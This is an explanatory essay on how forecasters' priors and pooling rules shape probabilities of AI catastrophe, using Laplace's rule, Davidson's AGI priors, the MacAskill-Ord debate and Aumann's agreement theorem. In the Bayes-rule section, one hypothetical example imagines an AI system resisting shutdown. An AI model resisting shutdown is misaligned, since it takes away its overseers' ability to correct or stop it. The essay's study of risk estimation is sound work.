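# Whose prior counts when combining judgments about unprecedented AI outcomes

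## What is a prior, and why does it matter so much for unprecedented events?

Governments, companies and charities that plan for advanced artificial intelligence need some idea of how likely its possible outcomes are. For the gravest outcomes they have no past cases to count, so they ask people for probabilities, and the answers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement* (French, Hanea and colleagues, 2021) traces theoretical work on combining several people's probabilities back to at least the 1960s. Combining them is hardest when people have seen much the same evidence but began with different beliefs about how likely the outcome was.

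Suppose a policymaker asks two careful forecasters how likely it is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. One answers 0.1%, the other 20%. Her cost-benefit analysis needs a single probability, so she must enter one number or explain why she won't. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6%. Neither method is obviously wrong, but their results differ by a factor of about six.

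The two figures are close to those in a real case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in 2023 during which eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI read background material and argued with each other. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier short-range tournaments. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Part of the gap seemed to come from their starting assumptions. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after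 humans came.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before taking a stated body of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability after taking it into account. The rule that connects them, Bayes' rule, is easiest to use with odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1/4, and 0.1% is odds of 1/999. The other ingredient is the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

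posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

In the derivation, H is the claim and E is the evidence. The probability of H given E is P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), and the probability of not-H given E is P(E|not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), which is often the hardest quantity to estimate.

Now give the policymaker's two forecasters the same evidence. Say a laboratory finds an AI system resisting shutdown, and both agree that such a finding is ten times likelier in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that isn't. The sceptic moves from 1/999 to 10/999, which is about 1%. The concerned forecaster moves from 1/4 to 10/4, which is about 71%. Other strengths of evidence give the same kind of result:

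| Bayes factor of the shared evidence | Sceptic, starting at 0.1% | Concerned forecaster, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 71% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.6% |

The concerned forecaster's odds stay about 250 times the sceptic's in every row, because multiplying both by the same Bayes factor leaves their ratio unchanged. The gap in percentage points can even widen. A Bayes factor of 10 takes it from 20 points to 70, although both forecasters read the same finding, agree exactly on how strong the evidence is, and apply the rule correctly. The sceptic would need a Bayes factor of 250 just to reach the concerned forecaster's starting point. Real forecasters often disagree about the Bayes factor too, a difficulty this example leaves out.

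### Two senses of "prior"

The definition above depends on the words "a stated body of evidence", and leaving them out causes a good deal of confusion. In everyday statistical use, a prior is relative to a body of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the word for a person's degrees of belief before they acquire the new evidence in question, so the posterior from one update becomes the prior for the next. But people also use "prior" for the starting point before any evidence at all, which some philosophers call an ur-prior.

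An ur-prior has to be much more than one number. In the encyclopedia's example, a researcher has observed a hundred ravens, all black. Whether this should make her more or less confident that the next one will be black depends on how her prior connected the first hundred to the next. Two people could both start at 50% for that next raven, obey the laws of probability, and move in opposite directions after seeing the hundred. So an ur-prior includes a person's whole way of learning from experience. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, meaning roughly one whose probabilities fit together. Objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This dispute, known as the problem of the priors, is unresolved. If the subjective Bayesians are right, the forecasters at 0.1% and 20% may both be rational.

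It is also doubtful that anyone has ever held an ur-prior. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, points out that on several accounts of evidence, a person could come into existence already having some evidence, so there would be no earlier time at which they held an ur-prior. One solution is to treat an ur-prior as a description of someone's evidential standards, meaning how they think evidence bears on claims, rather than as a state of mind they once had. An Oxford lecture handout, *The initial point of view*, similarly treats priors as hypothetical credences that we posit to judge whether a person's later credences are rational.

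Introspection is a poor guide to what someone would believe without her evidence. Meacham discusses an author who knows her books are popular and takes that as a sign that they are important. Had she not known they were popular, she would not have counted popularity as evidence of importance. So if she tries to identify her standards by imagining that she lacks this evidence, she will arrive at different ones. A forecaster would have at least as much trouble saying what she would think about AI if she had never heard of computers, extinctions or industrial revolutions, and nobody could check her answer.

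The probability a forecaster reports today is a posterior, based on everything she has read and lived through. It is a prior only relative to what she sees next. The opening figures in the adversarial collaboration, 0.10% and 25%, are priors in this sense, because they came before eight weeks of reading and debate, though after years of thinking about AI or about forecasting. The concerned group later moved from 25% to 20%, which is a fall in odds from 1/3 to 1/4. This change can't safely be read as a Bayes factor of 0.75 for the debate, because the figures are group medians and many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project.

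When someone says that two people "have different priors" about AI, they are therefore nearly always inferring it from the fact that the two looked at the same material and disagreed. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted under human direction, notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Different priors would produce that pattern, but so would different judgments about how much weight the data deserve.

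### Rain, and things that happen once

For many questions, differences in priors don't matter for long. Suppose two forecasters move to a new town. One expects rain on one day in ten, the other on one day in two, and each gives that estimate about as much weight as ten days of observation. Over the next 200 days it rains on 60. The first forecaster's estimate is now (1 + 60)/210, or 29%, and the other's is (5 + 60)/210, or 31%. They started 40 points apart and are now about two points apart. We can also score their daily forecasts to see whose prior was better.

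An existential catastrophe can happen at most once. Suppose a sceptic gives a 99.9% chance that no such catastrophe happens by 2100, and a concerned forecaster gives 80%. If 2100 arrives without one, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then favour the sceptic by only 56 to 44, after most of a century. A catastrophe would favour the concerned forecaster by a factor of 200, but there might be no survivors to use that evidence. The same problem applies to any unlikely event that would end the record of outcomes.

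*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that we should not test empirically whether AI will cause human extinction unless we are already confident that it won't. It adds that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the danger if the danger is real. The paper recommends looking for theoretical ways to advance the discussion. These may help, but they will persuade some people more than others. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics typically found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive and reserved their larger updates for real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities.

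The organisers of a large 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk could not wait for the outcomes, so they asked participants to predict one another's forecasts instead. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the best fifth at this task put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for those in the worst fifth. The paper takes this as a sign that the people who best understand their opponents' arguments favour lower estimates of risk. That may be right, but people with typical views also find it easier to guess what others will say, and typical views about extinction are not necessarily correct. Even for the arrival of human-level AI, a less final event, Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration, meaning whether events a person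 gives a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

### Three tasks for one number

An opinion pool is a rule for combining several people's probabilities into one. Dietrich and List (2014) give the simplest case in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, in which three climate experts put the chance of a given temperature rise at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the unweighted average is 0.5. There are many other rules, and Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single rule works for every occasion. The policymaker therefore has to know what she wants the number for. She might want the most accurate probability available, a summary of what the forecasters believe, or a basis for action among people who will go on disagreeing. In discussions of AI risk, people often don't distinguish these purposes, even though they call for different rules.

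If the policymaker wants accuracy, she need not treat the forecasters equally. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, remark that letting one person dictate the group's opinion may be acceptable for the sake of accuracy, provided that person is by far the most competent. If the policymaker had good reason to think the sceptic's prior was the sound one, she should write down 0.1%, because mixing in the other forecaster's 20% would only make the answer worse. But such reasons are scarce for an unprecedented event like this.

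Dietrich and List distinguish combining opinions to reflect the evidence from combining them to represent the individuals fairly. A summary has the second aim, which might require equal weights even when some members are more reliable than others. The result then depends on how many people from each side take part. With eleven sceptics at 0.12% and eleven concerned participants at 20%, the average is about 10%. With fifteen sceptics and seven concerned participants, it would be about 6%, even though nobody had changed their mind. A faithful summary of a group split this way would probably give both estimates and the number of people who hold each.

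A group can sometimes choose an action without pooling its probabilities. If a safeguard is justified whenever the risk exceeds 0.05%, both forecasters will vote for it. If the threshold is 5%, they split, and the safeguard passes if the averaging rule gives 10% but fails if it gives 1.6%. The forecasters may then settle on what Dietrich and List call a compromise, a probability that each adopts only when acting for the group, while keeping a private opinion. Even if they agreed on the probability, they might disagree on the action. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios and not optimising around a point estimate. The policymaker could reasonably cite this advice to explain her empty cell.

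Risk analysts draw a similar division according to who will use the judgments and who must answer for the result. In what French and colleagues call the expert problem, a decision-maker outside the group consults it and may correct for an expert she believes to be biased. In the group decision problem, the members are jointly accountable, so each has a claim to vote according to their own best beliefs, even if colleagues consider those beliefs poorly calibrated. In the textbook problem, experts give judgments for others to use later, in circumstances nobody has yet defined; the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are the standard example. Little has been written on this problem, perhaps because it has little structure. Most published surveys of AI risk fall into this third category. Their respondents have no particular decision in view, and an official who copies the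 median into a cost-benefit analysis treats a summary of opinion as the most accurate number available.

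## Where do priors about transformative AI come from?

People usually get a starting probability by asking how often something similar has happened before. An insurer pricing a policy for a new driver looks at past accidents among drivers in the same city, and perhaps narrows that group to drivers of the same age with the same kind of car. The set of past cases used to calculate the base rate is the reference class. Every driver belongs to many such sets, each with its own accident rate, and the data alone don't determine which one to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

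In car insurance, the choice of reference class does little harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that changing the dataset might move the estimate by 20%. For politics, where the choice is harder, they quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could compare it to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

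A forecaster's prior about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, depends a good deal on how they classify it. It can be classified as a technology that a scientific field is deliberately trying to build, as the latest in a very long line of labour-saving inventions, or as what would be the third upheaval of its size in human history.

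### Counting the years without a success

The French mathematician Laplace worked out what to expect when something has failed to happen n times in a row. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance p of producing the event, and that before the first year every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule multiplies the flat prior by this quantity, and rescaling so that the total is one gives the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next m years fail as well is the average of (1 − p)^m under that density:

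∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n+m) dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one success in those m years is whatever remains:

m/(n + m + 1)

To use the formula, a forecaster has to decide when the trials began. The usual date for AI is 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, which gives 70 failed years by 2026. The count could also start when people first had enough computing power to make success realistic, or when they first tried to save themselves work.

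| Start of the count | Failed years so far | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 26 | 27% |
| 1956, the founding of AI research | 70 | 12% |
| 1800, early in the industrial revolution | 226 | 4% |
| The beginnings of farming | 10,000 | 0.1% |

All four rows use the same rule and the same observation, that nobody has succeeded yet. The top and bottom rows still differ by a factor of about 270.

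Argument can close some of this gap. The bottom row gives a year of Neolithic farming the same weight as 2025 as an attempt at advanced AI, which is hard to defend. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried weighting each year since 5000 BC by population, by economic growth or by technological progress, which made the whole period up to 1956 equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. With those counts, Laplace's rule gives a probability of roughly 3% to 5% for the next decade. Weighting therefore reduces the gap between starting with the first farmers and starting in 1956 from a factor of more than a hundred to a factor of about three.

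### An attempt to discipline the choice

Davidson wrote that report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It is now a historical document, but it remains the most careful treatment of its kind. It dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what that person should believe about AGI in 2021.

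Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson thought much too high. The rule's flat prior implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have rejected those figures in 1956. The ten-year figure also depends on how long a trial is assumed to last, ranging from 83% with two-year trials to 99% with monthly ones.

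Davidson's remedy was to make the first year's chance an explicit input. If that chance is 1/N, then in the version Davidson preferred the chance for the next year, after n failures, is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2. When N is in the hundreds, 70 years of failure is only weak evidence that AGI is far off, because someone with that prior already expected a long wait. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

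This moves the difficulty to N, and to choose it Davidson went back to reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading | Most informative |
| Technologies with a transformative effect on work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
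| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but Davidson considered them least like AGI. The class that seemed most relevant was based on eleven hand-picked successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and successes are easier to remember than failed projects. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and combined them without a formula, settling on about 1/300. Davidson thought a reasonable person could differ from that estimate by a factor of three or more in either direction.

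Davidson estimated a 4% probability of AGI by 2036 when he assumed a 1/300 chance of success in the first year of research. His estimate rose when he measured research effort by growth in researchers or computing power instead of calendar years, because both were growing fast. His final estimate was 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

AI progress has since made the near-term probabilities in these forecasts far too low, because the method deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI systems were to the goal. In 2021 Davidson listed this omission as a reason to think the probabilities were too high, since the best systems were then nowhere near AGI. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years, partly because models were doing well on tests of machine-learning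 research.

The prior still matters to anyone who adds that evidence back in. With a first-year chance of 1/300 and 70 failures, the formula gives a 2.6% chance for the next decade. Raising that to even odds takes a Bayes factor of about 37, while raising the 0.1% in the farming row to even odds takes a factor of 1,000.

### Three starting points for catastrophe

Whether transformative AI ends in catastrophe is a separate question from its arrival and has its own reference classes. Three of these come up repeatedly, including in the structured debate between sceptics and concerned forecasters.

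One source is humanity's own survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to bound the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been below one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been about one in ten. The true rate is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over the 74 years to 2100, an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to 0.09%, close to the 0.1% that the median sceptic gave for an AI catastrophe. Humanity has survived partly because extinction is physically hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across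 a wide range of environments, and that people's ability to learn about the threat and respond would also have to be inadequate.

Only survivors can consult the record of human survival, so they will find an unbroken run whether the risk of extinction was large or small. Taken strictly, this would make the record worthless as evidence. But some checks don't depend on human survival, such as the extinction rates of other mammals, how long related human species typically lasted, and the frequency of mass extinctions. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall found their bounds consistent with all of these, and thought survivorship bias was unlikely to have distorted the bounds much.

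A more serious limitation, which they also acknowledged, is that the record gives no such guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced. The relevant period arguably began in 1945, when people acquired weapons that might destroy civilisation. Laplace's rule gives a 47% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 when applied to 81 years of survival, but 0.04% when applied to 200,000 years. Davidson's objection to the flat prior applies to the 47% as well, so nobody should adopt that figure. Even so, a long record of surviving asteroids and volcanoes is little evidence about AI unless one already believes that AI is no more dangerous than they are.

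People who start from the record of new technologies avoid that difficulty, because every technology was new once. Humanity has absorbed steam, electricity, nuclear power and genetic engineering, often despite confident predictions of disaster. MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* lists the train, the bicycle, genetically modified crops and many modern drugs among the things people feared more than they deserved. Makers of a technology also have a commercial reason to fix its faults, since customers want products that do what they are told. On this view, forecasters should expect a new technology to cause trouble at first and people to adapt to it afterward.

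How low a probability this justifies depends on the list of inventions. After fifty harmless inventions, Laplace's rule gives the fifty-first a 2% chance of being the exception, and after a thousand it gives 0.1%. MacAskill described his examples as anecdotes and wanted a systematic study of how often people overreact and underreact. Asbestos and leaded petrol would be examples of underreaction. None of the technologies in either group could make its own plans, and that ability is what most worries people about advanced AI.

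That feature leads the concerned to a different reference class, species that encountered a more capable species. In *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) report the common view that species now go extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the pre-human rate. They argue that the pre-human rate was substantially lower than the usual benchmark, which would make the increase even larger. Humans rarely set out to exterminate a species, but they wanted land, food and timber, and the animals that needed the same things could neither stop them nor bargain with them. If AI systems come to outmatch humans as humans outmatch other animals, and pursue goals that conflict with human needs, the comparison suggests that people could die out without anyone intending it.

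This class gives a lower base rate than one might expect, though. The usual benchmark for the time before humans is one extinction per million species per year. At a thousand times that rate, a species has a 0.1% chance of disappearing in a given year, or about 7% over the 74 years to 2100. At a hundred times the benchmark, the chance by 2100 is 0.7%. To get near the concerned group's 20% or 25%, a forecaster has to narrow the class to something like large mammals on continents that humans had newly reached. That may be reasonable, since humans, like mammoths, are large and slow to reproduce. But another forecaster could narrow it to species that the newcomer found useful, such as dogs and wheat, and get a figure close to zero. All these figures also assume that AI becomes more capable than people, so a forecaster who doubts that has to scale them down. Humans also differ from the other species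 in this class because they are designing the newcomer.

### MacAskill and Ord on the hinge of history

In all of these cases, people may have chosen the reference class that gives the answer they already had. A 2019 exchange between MacAskill and Toby Ord, also a philosopher, is useful because both took existential risk seriously, knew the same arguments and said exactly why they set their priors where they did.

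MacAskill's post examined the claim that we are living at the most influential time ever, sometimes called the hinge of history. By influential he meant, roughly, that a given amount of resources spent directly now would do more for the long-run future than at any other time. He supposed that civilisation had a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives an expected million centuries to come. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is one in a million. Spreading the prior evenly over only the first tenth of history raises it to just 1 in 100,000.

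Raising a prior of 1 in 100,000 to even 10% would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10,000. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance supplies a factor of about 3. MacAskill guessed that people at an unremarkable time would have a 1% chance of seeing apparently strong signs that theirs was the hinge. Such signs would then have a Bayes factor of at most 100, enough to raise 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. His own final estimate, which he called made-up and unstable, was between 0.1% and 1%. He added that the claim was suspicious as well as improbable. When a shuffled deck comes out in perfect order, it is more likely that something went wrong with the shuffle, and he thought it similarly more likely that something had gone wrong with the reasoning behind the claim.

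Ord replied that the conclusion depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior was wrong. When possibilities stretch indefinitely into the future, he argued, probability should fall with distance in time instead of being spread evenly up to an arbitrary end point. Extinction, or an event that permanently fixes society's values, can happen only once, and if it comes early it rules out everything later. Ord therefore used Laplace's rule, which gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century after 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* without such an event. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so when he counted people instead of centuries, the chance rose to 5%, or 2.5% under a variant that gives more weight to underlying probabilities near 0 and 1.

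Ord's prior is thousands of times as large as MacAskill's. The same Bayes factor of 100 that raises MacAskill's probability to 0.1% would raise a 5% prior to 84%. Ord claimed only that the available evidence could easily raise his figure above 10%.

MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule would give the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. In a population of three, the rule's chances of being the most influential person add up to only 75%, although someone must be. The rule's answer also depends on whether the count begins with the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit superlatives when the size of the population is known, and said he meant it for events that can't happen again once they have happened. He thought MacAskill's approach went too far, because it seemed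 to make extinction in the coming century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the dangers.

MacAskill and Ord were partly answering different questions. MacAskill's prior, spread evenly over everyone who will ever live, makes sense for "am I among the most influential people?", while Ord's, which declines over time, makes sense for "will the decisive event happen this century?" An AI catastrophe is the kind of event Ord had in mind, so his prior fits it better, although he has no good answer for when to start counting. He called choosing a prior something of an art, like choosing axioms. MacAskill said that before the exchange he would have attributed their difference to the weight each gave the arguments about extinction and the fixing of values. Two philosophers who knew each other's work could still be wrong about where they disagreed, so a survey of strangers is unlikely to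 locate its respondents' disagreements more reliably.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, restated the argument in terms of people instead of centuries. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million, and the evidence would have to raise it by a factor of 10 million to reach 10%. By the 2025 interview he had moved a long way in the other direction. He had been informally comparing forecasts that extend broad historical trends with forecasts based on how a particular process works, and he thought the second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. This bears more on his suspicion of faulty reasoning than on the evenly spread prior, since people whose reasoning has a good record have less reason to suspect it.

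### Are the numbers worth having at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that governments should not use the probabilities at issue in disputes like this one. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to extrapolate from past cases, but human extinction caused by AI has no adequate reference class. In their view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to derive the risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids by extending the observed relation between size and frequency, but no comparable theory exists for technology and its governance. The third is to offer her own judgment, and they describe such probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

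They say a good track record doesn't justify trusting a forecaster's judgment here, because it comes from questions of a different kind and doesn't show whether the forecaster makes errors about very rare events. They also suspect that the forecasts mostly reflect the priors people held when they took up the subject, since there is so little evidence to change anyone's mind. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they do object to using them to justify state power. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that people don't have to accept a forecaster's hunch as a reason.

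The journalist Amanda Shendruk makes the same case more bluntly in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). She calls the probability of doom a hunch with a percent sign and says that combining many experts' figures just turns many baseless numbers into one. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects a pooling rule to supply evidence that the forecasters lacked.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and writer Tim Harford (2026) responds to a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford asks what such numbers are for. He notes that people often make predictions for small talk, attention or reputation, and that even an accurate prediction can miss the point. A maker of mainframe computers once forecast world demand for computing power with great care but did not seriously consider whether that demand would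 be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles. Harford sees more promise in a project of Tetlock's in which AI forecasters also estimate the chances of smaller disasters, beginning with the loss of a thousand lives, because people can observe those and might learn from them about larger ones.

Some people inside the field accept much of this and give a number anyway. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He claims no precision for the figure and means it to convey that the most basic debates remain open and that people must act before they are settled. But open debates don't by themselves justify even odds. Davidson ran into the same problem with Laplace's flat prior, which was meant to express ignorance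 but implied a 50% chance of success in the first year.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government's decisions imply a probability even if it refuses to write one down. Suppose a restriction on AI development would cost one unit and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost a thousand. The restriction is worth having if the risk exceeds 0.2%, so a government that compares costs and benefits and then declines has treated the risk as lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a figure themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of 15% as techno-optimistic, they remarked that it was about a thousand times too high to be called that. That puts their boundary for optimism near 0.015%, and it is hard to see how they could have chosen it without some idea of how large the risk is.

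They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. A court that acquits a defendant for lack of proof hasn't declared him probably innocent, and a government might likewise decline to restrict AI without believing that the risk is small. This justifies waiting for better reasons, but it doesn't support their further claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which needs evidence as much as the forecasts do. They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader of the essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, but someone still has to decide how much is enough, and people whose priors are 0.1% and 20% will ask for very different amounts.

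## Why do so many models assume a common prior?

Most economic models assume that all parties start from the same prior, so their probabilities differ only when their information does. Under this common prior assumption, a sceptic who gives an AI outcome a 0.1% probability and a concerned forecaster who gives it 20% can't have seen the same evidence. Economists call the view behind the assumption Harsanyi's doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. Robert Aumann, also a game theorist, summarised it in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) as the view that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

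Economists widely assume a common prior. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, quotes Aumann's 1987 remark that common priors are explicit or implicit in the vast majority of work on people with different information, including work on auctions, insurance, bargaining and securities trading. Aumann added that authors sometimes mention that priors might differ, then return to a common one for their theorems.

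If the doctrine is true, the gap between 0.1% and 20% comes from a mistake or from evidence that one side has not yet shared, and competent people should be able to close it by talking long enough. Aumann pointed out that much of the literature on reconciling probabilities seemed to assume the doctrine. He wrote that reconciling them makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

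### Aumann's theorem

Aumann showed that people with the same priors cannot, in his phrase, "agree to disagree." If two people have the same prior, each applies Bayes' rule to whatever they have learned, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people learned quite different things. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

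The proof is short. Each way the world might be is a state, and what a person learns is a set of states they can't tell apart. If the first person's posterior for an event is common knowledge, there is a larger set of states, P, within which that person would report the same probability, q₁, whatever they had learned. Their prior probability for the event given P is an average of those posteriors, so it must also be q₁. By the same reasoning, the second person's prior probability for the event given P must be q₂. Since the two people share a prior, q₁ = q₂. Aumann called this mathematically trivial and said he published it with some diffidence.

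Two people with the same prior can disagree even when each knows the other's posterior. Suppose there are four equally likely states and an event that is true in states 1 and 4. The first person learns whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and the second learns whether it is in {1,2,3} or is 4. If the state is 2, the first person assigns the event a probability of 1/2 and the second assigns it 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. But the second person can't exclude state 3, in which the first would not know whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. The second person therefore doesn't know that the first knows the second's figure, so their posteriors are not common knowledge and can differ.

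A version of the theorem still holds without full common knowledge, which sounds like too much to ask of anyone. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) weakens the requirement in one way and finds that substantial disagreement remains impossible. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes another version, in which everyone need only give the posteriors a probability of at least p, give at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. Two people with a common prior can then differ by at most 1 − p. With p at 95%, the limit is five percentage points, so forecasters at 0.1% and 20% would be well outside it. Forecasters at 0.1% and 5% would be within it, even though one thinks catastrophe is fifty times as likely as the other does. A limit in percentage points is loose for rare events, and many of the disputed AI outcomes are very rare in the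 view of at least one side.

### An exchange of probabilities

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall that when they came across Aumann's paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. In 1982 they showed how two people could reach agreement just by repeatedly telling each other their probabilities and updating. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through an example of the process.

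There are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and the event is true in states 3 and 4. Bob learns which of the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Carly learns which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Each knows the other's three sets but is not told what the other has learned. The true state is 1.

Bob knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3. The event is true in only one of these, so he announces 1/3. Carly has narrowed the state to four possibilities, and the event is true in two of them, so she announces 1/2. Neither learns anything yet. Carly already knew that Bob had seen either {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and he would have announced 1/3 in both cases. Bob can infer from her 1/2 that she saw {1,2,3,4}, but he could have worked that out already. They therefore repeat their figures in the second round.

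Carly now learns something from Bob not changing his estimate. If he had seen {4,5,6}, her first announcement would have told him that the state was 4, the only state in both his set and hers, and he would have become certain. He stayed at 1/3, so he must have seen {1,2,3}. Carly rules out state 4 and lowers her estimate to 1/3 as well. Further announcements don't change either estimate.

Next, Carly has a different prior. She thinks state 3 is twice as likely as each of the other states, and both she and Bob know this. Given {1,2,3,4}, her weights are now 1, 1, 2 and 1. The states in the event have 3 of the total weight of 5, so her probability starts at 3/5. Bob's reasoning doesn't change, and neither does her inference from his silence. After the second round she rules out state 4 as before, which leaves weights of 1, 1 and 2, and her probability falls to 1/2.

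| Round | Bob | Carly, with Bob's prior | Carly, with double weight on state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 3 and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the last column, Bob and Carly stay permanently at 1/3 and 1/2. Both know that the state is 1, 2 or 3, both know that the other knows it, and neither has any private information left or has made a mistake. Carly's final odds are twice Bob's because she gave state 3 twice the weight in her prior. Talking lowered her probability by ten percentage points and so narrowed the gap from 27 points to 17, but the remaining 17 points never came from a difference in information. An onlooker who saw the gap narrow might well expect, wrongly, that another hour of talk would close it.

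Even with a common prior, people may agree on a figure that isn't the best one available to them. Liang gives a second example with four equally likely states and an event that is true in states 1 and 4. One person learns whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and the other learns whether it is in {1,3} or {2,4}. Each gives the event a probability of 1/2 whatever they learn, so their announcements carry no information and they agree at once. If the true state is 1 and they had instead told each other what they saw, both would have known that the event was certain.

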